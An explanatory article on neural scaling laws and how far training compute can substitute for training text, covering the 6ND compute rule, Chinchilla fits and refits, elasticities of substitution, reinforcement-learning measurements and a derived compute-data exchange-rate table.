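# How much compute can replace training data, and data compute: the measured trade-off in neural scaling laws

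## Compute, data and loss in training a model

Training a language model takes text and computation. A developer feeds text through the model, compares its prediction for each next piece of text with the piece that actually follows, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If a rule limits the amount of text but not the computation, or the reverse, can the developer compensate by using more of the unrestricted input?

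How much compute can replace training data is partly a matter of measurement. Researchers have trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results. These curves, called neural scaling laws, predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of compute. Developers mostly use them for planning. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) describe them as a way to reduce the risk of expensive training runs by predicting the performance of large models from small, cheap experiments. But a curve that includes both data and compute also gives the rate at which one replaces the other, and someone writing a rule could use it for that purpose.

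### The vocabulary

A language model is a very large formula, and training sets the adjustable numbers in it, which are called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is 7 billion in a model that is small by present standards and 405 billion in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

Training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that a token is about 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. The count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text, but common tokenizers give similar counts.

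The tokens in a training run can be counted in two ways. U, the unique tokens, is the amount of distinct text available, and D, the processed tokens, is the amount that passes through the model, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the data, so three epochs over a trillion unique tokens make D three trillion while U stays at one trillion. Published figures for "training data" usually refer to U. Our World in Data (2026) defines it that way, giving the example of someone learning to identify birds from 100 photos, where the training data size is 100 however often the learner goes back over them. A cap on U alone would still let a developer repeat data, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training for up to four epochs works almost as well as training on the same amount of fresh text.

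Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP in the whole run. It doesn't depend on speed, so a slow cluster running for a year can use the same C as a fast one running for a month.

Loss measures a model's error. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Certainty in the right token gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives about 3. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Researchers compute it on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data, because a model can memorise passages it has processed many times, and a low loss on those would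 be poor evidence of how well it predicts other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, judge their models by held-out loss partly because it correlated with benchmark performance in their own tests and in earlier work.

### Why training compute is about 6ND

Nearly every parameter is a weight in a matrix. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. That is the forward pass, and it yields the prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, to find out how each weight should change. The computer goes through the same matrices twice more, once to carry the error signal back to the layer before and once to work out each weight's share in the error, again at two operations per parameter each time. Two plus four is six, so for N parameters and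 D processed tokens

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gadre and colleagues trained a model of nearly this size, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 138 billion tokens. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand of them would finish the training run in around four hours.

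The rule agrees well with published figures. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of language models with their compute and dataset sizes. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, should have taken 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, and the table has 5.8 × 10²³. Alibaba's Qwen3 looks like an exception at first. It has 235 billion parameters and a dataset of 36 trillion tokens, yet the table gives only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of what the formula seems to require. The reason is that Qwen3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, here 22 billion parameters. With N set to 22 billion the formula gives the right number. (It also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which involves no parameters and is usually a small share of the total.)

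The formula also gives D when the compute and N are known. The same table lists Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model from Meta, with a dataset of about 110 billion tokens and a training compute of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that compute by 6N gives a D of roughly 440 billion tokens, so Meta must have gone over the corpus about four times.

Because D is a factor in C, the two inputs are not independent. Under this formula, a developer who has run out of text can use more compute only by training a bigger model or training for more epochs. A developer at a compute ceiling who finds more text can process it only by making the model proportionally smaller. For example, 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, or one with 3.5 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens, and these two runs generally end at different losses. The compute-optimal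 split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is 20N, then C grows with the square of D, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the text.

### A power law with a floor

Nearly all scaling laws are power laws, with or without a floor. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If there is a floor, this rule applies only to the part of the loss above it.

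As an invented example, let the loss be 2 + x^(−0.3), where x is the scale of training relative to some starting point. The loss is 3 at the start, 2.50 at ten times the scale, 2.25 at a hundred times and 2.13 at a thousand times. Every tenfold increase halves the reducible loss, which is the amount above 2, but no increase brings it to zero. Each halving takes ten times as much extra input as the one before, with 9 extra units for the first, 90 for the second and 900 for the third.

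Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, so even a perfect model would have to divide its probability between them.

With two inputs, parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla formula has a floor plus a separate shrinking term for each. How far compute can replace data depends mostly on this separation. Suppose that in the example each term supplies half of the initial reducible loss of 1. A developer with unlimited compute but no more text can enlarge the model until the parameter term nearly vanishes, which lowers the loss from 3 to a little over 2.5. The data term stays at 0.5, so the practical floor is 2.5, well above the floor of 2 that the text itself imposes.

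### Compute grows faster than text

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of around 10,000-fold. The growth has come from using more chips at once, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs may soon stop contributing, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027 on current trends. Longer training has supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, so growth could slow even without legal limits unless developers add chips faster. New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) put training compute at 18 quintillion operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in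 2026.

Public human text grows by a few percent a year. Kim and colleagues use 3%, and Villalobos and colleagues give a wide range, 0 to 10%, because their proxies conflict. The size of Google's index seems to have been flat for a decade, while the number of internet users rises by 2 to 4% a year. But 2 to 16% of links die each year, so a good deal of new text must be appearing just to keep the index level. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open training sets, at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more each month. That works out at 12 to 20% a year, but it includes repeat visits, because crawlers often return to pages they have already crawled.

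Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of web text by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes, and dividing by about four bytes per token. Those middle values give about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation over the full uncertainty of each gives a median of 510 trillion. Based on filtering experiments, they think developers can train on only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the model. Developers can also repeat the remaining text, and the estimate counts this as multiplying the stock by up to five. Keeping a fifth of the text and multiplying by three for repetition gives just over 300 trillion tokens, close to the published figure for what they call the effective stock.

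| Stock | Tokens, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion (95%) |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion (95%) |
| Whole web, including private platforms and messages | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion (95%) |
| Effective stock, adjusted for quality and repetition | 300 trillion | 100–1,000 trillion (90%) |

The last row already includes repetition, so the usable stock in terms of U is nearer 100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of the large stock in the third row would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone could use it, because much of it is private messages, the quality is low, and it is split among competing companies.

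The 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all the available text. The median is 2028 for compute-optimal training, at a run size of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than is optimal so that the finished model is cheaper to run. With five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the date moves up to 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the 2026–2032 window, alongside claims by leading researchers that the good text has already run out.

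Epoch AI's newer figures show language-model datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, compared with the 2.4-fold that Villalobos and colleagues measured. At the newer rate, datasets would grow from the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3 in April 2025 to 300 trillion around the end of 2026. An estimate based on compute gives a later date. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, if all of it went into ordinary training on text, would need only about 58 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, and with compute growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028 or early 2029. It is hard for outsiders to tell which estimate is closer because, according to Stanford HAI, several of the leading developers no longer disclose how much data they use.

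In 2022 the same group had forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. They also showed that training on the same text for several epochs does little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on technique, and some techniques use more compute to get more out of the same text.

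A general objection to limiting a single resource is that people will buy a substitute, so the limit changes their spending more than their results. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the substitute is needed to replace the limited resource, and on whether substitution stops working at some point. Researchers have measured both for compute and data. Villalobos and colleagues make a rough estimate using a toy model based on the Chinchilla formula, in which they hold the data at 300 trillion tokens and let the size of the language model grow without limit. The gain levels off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would have achieved with enough text to match. By the square-root rule, that run would have needed about ten times the text, so in this toy model unlimited compute can make up for at most a roughly tenfold shortage of data.

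## What an exchange rate between compute and data is

The tenfold limit in the toy model of Villalobos and colleagues is the far end of an equal-loss curve, which consists of all the combinations of compute and data that reach the same loss. A developer who repeats a training run with slightly less text needs extra compute to reach the same loss, and still more compute if more text is removed. Each loss has its own curve, and the curves for lower losses lie further out because a better model requires more of at least one input.

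### The slope of the curve

The exchange rate is the slope of an equal-loss curve in percentages: how many percent more compute a developer needs for each percent of data removed. For small changes,

exchange rate = −(dC / C) ÷ (dU / U), at constant loss,

where dC and dU are the changes in compute and in unique tokens. The minus sign makes the rate positive, since one input rises as the other falls. Data means U here, because repeating text is one of the ways in which compute replaces data.

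At an exchange rate of 2, making up for 1% less text takes about 2% more compute, and making up for 1% less compute takes about 0.5% more text. A high rate means data is hard to replace with compute.

The rate usually changes along the curve, so an average is useful for a large cut in text, ln(C₂/C₁) ÷ ln(U₁/U₂). If halving the text means quadrupling the compute, the average rate is ln 4 ÷ ln 2 = 2, though the rate may have been much lower for the first percent of text removed and much higher for the last. A developer deciding whether to license a few more books needs the local rate, while someone drafting a rule that would halve the supply needs the average.

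### How quickly the rate worsens

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe the same kind of trade-off between machines and workers. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a 1% change in the slope, now measured in raw units (FLOP per token). If σ is high, a developer can replace a lot of data before each further token takes noticeably more compute to replace. Each 1% rise in compute per unique token changes the exchange rate by (1/σ − 1)%, so the rate stays constant at σ = 1 and rises in proportion to compute per unique token at σ = 0.5.

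Suppose 10 units of compute and 10 units of data give a certain result. The table shows how much compute is needed to get the same result with less data.

| Data left | Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 12.5 | 13.3 | impossible |
| 6 | 14 | 16.7 | 30 | impossible |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | impossible | impossible |
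| 1 | 19 | 100 | impossible | impossible |

When two inputs are perfect substitutes, one unit of either always replaces one unit of the other, so their sum stays constant, here at 20. When they must be used in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, the scarcer input limits the result and a surplus of the other is useless. At σ = 1, the product of the inputs stays at 100, so each 1% cut in data requires about 1% more compute, however little data is left.

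In the σ = 0.5 column, 1/C + 1/U stays at 1/5, and the local exchange rate equals C/U. This rate is 1 at the start, 5 when 6 units of data are left, and 10 when 5.5 are left. Its average over the cut from 10 units to 6 is only about 2.2. As the data falls toward 5 units, the compute required grows without limit.

That limit is a data floor, the least data with which a given result is possible however much compute the developer spends. An elasticity that stays constant below one always produces a floor. The general formula for a constant elasticity is

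Q^(−r) = a × C^(−r) + (1 − a) × U^(−r), with r = (1 − σ)/σ,

where Q is the quality of the result and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If σ is below one, r is positive and each term shrinks as its input grows. Staying on the same curve means keeping the sum of the two terms the same. The most that extra compute can do is shrink its own term to zero, and then the data term has to equal the whole sum, which happens at U = (1 − a)^(1/r) × Q. Below that amount of data the sum is too large whatever C is. The argument works the other way round too, so compute also has a floor. If σ is above one, r is negative, the terms grow with their inputs, and either input can supply the whole sum alone.

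The floor depends strongly on σ. With equal weights and equal starting amounts, as in the table, it is half the starting data for σ = 0.5, about a ninth for σ = 0.76 and about a fiftieth for σ = 0.85. Measuring an elasticity below one at a single point doesn't prove that a floor exists, because the elasticity could rise towards one further along the curve. Any estimate of the floor therefore assumes that the formula holds beyond the range where it has been tested.

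### Model size against data

The figure of 0.76 comes from *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), in which Hao and Merrill model a company that chooses the size of a language model and the amount of training text to maximise its profit. They derive the elasticity of substitution in the Chinchilla law, where one term of the loss shrinks as N^(−α) and another as D^(−β). They define quality as one divided by the reducible loss, but any measure that rises as the loss falls would give the same elasticity, because it depends only on the shape of the equal-loss curves.

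Their general formula amounts to 1/σ = 1 + a weighted average of α and β. The weights depend on the developer's position on the curve, but σ always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). The original Chinchilla exponents are about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and their mean gives a σ of 0.76. Hao and Merrill also list four other fits, with exponents from 0.18 to 0.37, which would put σ between 0.73 and 0.85. That range is wide, given how much the floor changes across it.

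Any law that adds separate shrinking terms has an elasticity below one, whatever values researchers fit to it. The training runs determine only how far below one the elasticity is.

The 0.76 is also for trading model size against data, rather than compute against data. Because C ≈ 6ND, cutting the tokens by 1% in a run where every token is new also cuts compute by 1%. If a model 3% larger then restores the loss, compute has risen by only about 2%. In general, the exchange rate for compute is the rate for model size minus one. At the compute-optimal split the rate for model size is exactly 1, so replacing a very small amount of text requires almost no extra compute. Under the same law, the elasticity for compute against data is zero at the compute-optimal split and rises towards 1/(1 + α), or about 0.75, as text becomes very scarce.

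For the rest of their analysis, Hao and Merrill replace the Chinchilla law with a fixed-proportions law, in which quality is the smaller of a size term and a data term. They consider this a reasonable approximation because size and data are complements, meaning that σ is below one. In their data-limited case, the best model size then depends only on the amount of text and the quality of the algorithms, so cheaper computing just lowers the training bill. This simplification may be fine for studying profit, but it rules out making up for missing text with a larger model. In the equal-weights example with σ = 0.76, a larger model can make up for nearly nine tenths of the missing text.

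### Data, steps and size in image classification

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, separate two ways of spending compute: longer training and a larger model. They needed the cost of accuracy to work out when it pays a firm to automate a visual task. They started with a Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model, already trained on 500 randomly chosen categories from the ImageNet collection, and trained it further on tasks built from the other 500. The tasks had 2, 10, 100 or 500 categories, with 13 to 1,300 images per category, and the models had 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. They collected 50 observations for each of 80 configurations, or 4,000 in all. They then fitted a law with separate terms for data, training steps and model size, each of which shrinks as its input grows, and calculated the elasticity for each pair of inputs at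 100,000 images, a million steps and 5 million parameters.

| Classes | Data and steps | Data and model size | Steps and model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 2, corrected | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The corrected row is not in the original. The appendix prints the elasticity formulas upside down and gives the inputs positive powers where the fitted law requires negative ones. Correcting both errors changes the two-class values a lot and the 500-class values very little.

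Li and colleagues conclude that on simple tasks the inputs replace each other at a nearly constant rate, and that on complex tasks a developer has to increase them together. After the correction, the claim about simple tasks looks weaker. Data and steps still become harder to exchange as the number of classes grows, from 0.89 to about 0.69, but data and model size start at 0.75, which leaves little room for a decline. The trade-off between data and steps is the closest to the one between data and compute, because at a fixed model size, training for more steps on the same images means using more compute.

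They also take the value of 0.98 to mean that about 1% more data makes up for 1% fewer steps. That confuses the elasticity with the exchange rate. An elasticity of one means that the rate is constant along the curve, but that constant could be 1 or 20. Their own figures for how performance responds to each input imply that, on the two-class task at the same scale, making up for 1% fewer steps takes about 2.3% more data.

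All these results come from adapting a small model already trained to process images, so they are weak evidence of what the exchange rate would be for training a language model from scratch.

### Prices, algorithms and researchers

The market price of data is a different quantity. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects the reported terms of licensing deals. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Microsoft paid $5,000 per title for HarperCollins books. Common Crawl is free. A $5,000 book of 125,000 tokens costs 4 cents a token. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that book once takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 13 seconds on an H100, which costs less than a cent at a rental price of $2 an hour.

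These prices affect where on the curve a developer chooses to be, but not how much the book lowers the loss. The cheapest point is where the slope of the curve, in FLOP per token, equals the price of a token divided by the price of a FLOP, and σ measures how far that point moves when prices change. If data becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a developer with σ = 0.5 will use about 5% more compute per token. Unlike a price, a legal cap can make part of the curve unavailable no matter how much a developer is willing to spend.

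Better algorithms shift the whole curve. The 2026 paper *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* similarly separates the compute variable in a scaling law from the efficiency with which developers turn hardware and methods into useful compute. Hao and Merrill take a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from Epoch AI's trend figures.

Such gains can look like substitution. In the σ = 0.5 example, suppose a new method makes each unit of compute as effective as three were before. With 6 units of data, a developer now needs 10 units of compute instead of 30. The method has moved the developer to a new curve, on which cutting data from 10 to 6 units still triples the compute, from 3.3 to 10, and the data floor is still 5. A method that got more out of each token would lower the floor. An observer who compares the new run with an older one that used 10 units of each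 sees the same result with 40% less data, and might wrongly conclude that data can be replaced without extra compute. To measure an exchange rate, researchers therefore have to hold the training method fixed, or at least count only the changes in method that a developer makes in response to having less data.

Research labour is another input that compute might replace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between the compute that AI companies use for research and the work of their researchers. Measuring compute directly gives 2.58, which would make the two easy to exchange. An alternative version, which measures compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments, gives −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from the zero of fixed proportions. The estimates rest on a few years of data from four companies, and it isn't clear which version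 is right. Neither figure has any bearing on how much text a training run needs. (Developers can also trade compute in training for compute spent while the finished model answers, which is yet another exchange.)

### A direct measurement in reinforcement learning

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between data and compute in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, they measured how much data and compute a program needs to reach a given level of performance. They used 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure stand or run, and small networks of 150,000 to about 5 million parameters. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's statement that the elasticities between data and compute "remain empirically undetermined" is therefore too strong for at least this field.

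In the methods they studied, a network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. Every action in the simulator yields one new data point, a record of the situation, the action, the reward and what came next. The program stores these records and updates the network on batches drawn from them. The updates-to-data ratio, k, is the number of updates per new record. A developer can raise k to use more compute instead of collecting more data. The number of distinct records corresponds to U in a language model.

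Raising k without adjusting other training settings makes the results worse. The network fits its old records too closely, and after many updates it becomes less able to learn from later ones. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches and smaller adjustments per update counteract this, and they fitted rules for how both should shrink as k rises. Their exchange rate therefore assumes that a developer retunes these settings for each value of k. A developer who kept the settings for k = 2 throughout would need more compute to save the same amount of data.

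The data needed for a given performance fits a minimum plus a power law:

U = U_min + (b/k)^α.

For the DeepMind Control suite tasks, the fitted version is U = U_min × (1 + (k/0.45)^(−0.74)). U_min ranges from 24,000 records for swinging up a pole on a cart to 380,000 for making a humanoid stand.

Compute is 10 × N × B × k × U, where B is the batch size. The factor is 10 instead of 6 because each update takes three forward passes and one backward pass. The best batch size falls as k^(−0.47), so compute per record grows only as k^0.53. On the pole task each record goes through the network about 540 times at k = 1 and about 1,600 times at k = 8. Putting the two laws together gives the whole curve:

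| Updates per record (k) | Data, as a multiple of the minimum | Compute, relative to k = 1 | Local exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

Going from one update to eight reduces the data needed by 28% but takes 2.2 times the compute, an average rate of about 2.4. The local rate rises nearly sixfold over that range, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4. The trade-off is much better on the four tasks from OpenAI Gym, an older suite, where the same change reduces the data needed by 55% and takes 1.8 times the compute. The average rate there is about 0.7, and the elasticity is about 0.5. So the average rate differs threefold between two sets of simulated tasks, even with the same kind of algorithm.

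The curve also has a limit at the other end, a minimum amount of compute. In many of the environments, lowering k eventually stops saving compute, because the program needs so much more data that processing it uses up the compute saved on updates.

The evidence for the curve is better than the evidence for the data floor. On the Gym tasks, Rybkin and colleagues fitted the law without the two lowest settings of k, then without the two highest, and each time it predicted the results at the omitted settings well. But U_min is the value that the formula approaches as k goes to infinity, a limit that nobody has tested. At k = 8, the data needed is within 12% of the estimated minimum on the Control tasks but still 62% above it on the Gym tasks, so the floor for the Gym tasks is mostly extrapolation.

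To find the best point on the curve, Rybkin and colleagues combine compute and data into a single budget, C + δU (they write it C + δD), where δ is the amount of compute that one more record counts as. They chose δ to imitate running time, at 10¹⁰ FLOP per record for the Control tasks and half that for Gym. A real robot, which is slow and breaks, would need a far higher δ. Changing δ moves the best point along the curve but doesn't change the curve itself. With an elasticity of 0.4, doubling δ raises the best amount of compute per record by about a third. They found that the best k falls by a factor of about 3.4 for each tenfold increase in the budget, so at these values of δ, a developer aiming for higher performance should rely more on new data and less on extra updates.

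Model size stayed fixed in those experiments, which left out one of the two main ways to spend compute. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied both, and fitted a law with an extra term:

U = U_min + (a/k)^α + (b/N)^β.

They then compared ways of using the same amount of compute. Programs that put all of their extra compute into more updates needed 26% more data on average than those with the best mix of updates and network size, and programs that put it all into larger networks needed 11% more. Measuring an exchange rate with either quantity held fixed therefore makes data look harder to replace than it is. They recommend enlarging the model and raising k slightly.

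Part of the reason for mixing is that small networks train on their own poor estimates of future reward. Large batches make them fit the errors in those estimates more closely. Larger networks produce better estimates, so they can use larger batches. This problem arises only when a network learns from its own estimates, so language models that predict human text don't have it.

Fu and colleagues' law predicts the data needed with an average error of 10% in the settings they fitted and 18% outside that range. It still includes a minimum data requirement that neither more updates nor a larger network can remove, and this minimum is again an extrapolation.

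## The exchange rate when every token is new

In the simplest case, a training run uses each piece of text once, so D equals U. A developer who has less text can then use extra compute only by making the model larger. Researchers have measured this case most thoroughly, and the exchange rate follows from their formula with a few lines of algebra.

### How researchers fitted the law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Larger models reached the same loss with fewer tokens, which is a trade of compute for data. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Developers built models accordingly.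 GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Two years later, a DeepMind team gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, always for less than one epoch, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss within each, where larger models got fewer tokens. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. By all three methods,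 model size and text should grow at nearly the same rate, each by a factor of about three for ten times the compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports a test of two language models trained with the same compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

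Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the loss improves as it falls. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the OpenAI team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and measured losses partway through. At 20 billion tokens the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned for 20 billion tokens. The team therefore overestimated the best amount of text at small budgets and underestimated how fast that amount grows with compute.

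Another part came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers and holds a large share of a small model's parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Pearce and Song in which including these parameters raised the size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. That difference is large enough to account for the older advice by itself. With a data exponent of 0.37, a size exponent of 0.135 makes the best model size grow as C^0.73, the rate Kaplan and colleagues reported.

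The formula that the DeepMind team fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, A/N^α is the size term and B/D^β is the data term. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit.

The original fit was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the DeepMind data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, where each dot's position gave the size and compute and its colour gave the loss. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. And the confidence intervals were so narrow that the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The DeepMind researchers confirmed the reason. Their fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and because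 the resulting numbers were so small, it stopped before it had found the best fit. (Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made things worse.)

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The refitted law gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that number to actual compute-optimal runs rather than to the fitted constants. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that some parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the model dimensions printed beside them, but the best ratio stays near 20 whichever counts are used. The ratio is less certain for runs far larger than those in the fit. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the refitted law is consistent with 4 to 40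 tokens per parameter, or roughly 8 to 26 trillion tokens.

### Deriving the rate

None of these papers derives the rate below, so it isn't a published result, but it needs only their law and C ≈ 6ND. Putting N = C/(6D) into the law gives

L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β.

Now suppose compute and data change slightly while the loss stays the same. A model that is 1% larger has a size term α% smaller, and 1% less text makes the data term β% larger. Because N = C/(6D), the percentage change in model size is the change in compute minus the change in data. For the two effects on the loss to cancel,

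α(A/N^α) × (d ln C − d ln D) + β(B/D^β) × d ln D = 0,

and therefore

d ln C / d ln D = 1 − (βB/D^β) / (αA/N^α).

The exchange rate is this slope with the sign reversed, (βB/D^β)/(αA/N^α) − 1. The numerator is how much the loss rises when the text is cut by a small percentage, and the denominator is how much it falls when the model grows by the same percentage. The subtracted 1 is the compute saved by processing fewer tokens.

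The formula shows why the rate is zero at the compute-optimal split. If a developer with fixed compute could lower the loss by using 1% less text and a 1% larger model, or by doing the opposite, the original split would not have been optimal. So at the optimal split, the effects of less text and a larger model on the loss must be equal in size, which makes their ratio 1 and the rate 1 − 1 = 0. The equal-loss curve gives the same result, because the compute-optimal run uses the least compute of all runs that reach a given loss, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point.

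The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore rises on both sides of the optimal amount of text. With less text, the developer needs a larger model, and with more, the developer uses extra compute to process it. So extra text can replace compute only for a developer who has less than the optimal amount. A developer whose compute is below the minimum for a given loss can't reach that loss with any amount of new text of the same kind, though better-quality text may lower that minimum.

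The original constants, which were affected by the fitting error, give an exchange rate of 0.4 at Chinchilla's size and data, so even a tiny cut in text would require more compute. The corrected constants give −0.03, which is effectively zero. For Gopher, which has four times Chinchilla's parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text, the corrected constants give 1.8.

### What missing text costs

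The slope changes over larger cuts in data, so the calculation has to follow the curve. At the optimum, the data term makes up α/(α + β) of the reducible loss and the size term makes up the rest. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the data term makes up 48.6% and the size term 51.4%.

Suppose a developer has half the optimal amount of text. The data term grows by a factor of 2^0.37, or 1.29, which adds 14.2% of the original reducible loss. To keep the total loss the same, the size term has to fall from 51.4% to 37.2%, which is 0.723 of its old value. That requires a model 0.723^(−1/0.35) = 2.52 times larger. The larger model trains on half as many tokens, so compute rises by a factor of 2.52 × 0.5 = 1.26.

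In general, if x is the text as a fraction of the optimal amount,

C/C_opt = x × [1 − (α/β)(x^(−β) − 1)]^(−1/α).

| Text, relative to optimum | Model size | Training compute | Local exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.15 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1/4 | 18 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 1/5 | 67 | 13 | 6.9 |
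| 1/6 | 540 | 91 | 17 |
| below about 1/7 | impossible | impossible | |

The formula does not depend on A, B, E or the target loss, so the table applies to both small experiments and frontier runs as long as the exponents stay the same.

Small shortages of text require little extra compute. A developer with 10% less text than the optimum needs only 0.4% more compute. Near the optimum, the fractional increase in compute is roughly ½(α + β)(ln x)², where x is the ratio of available text to the optimum, so doubling a small shortage roughly quadruples the extra compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had already observed that models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size need little additional compute.

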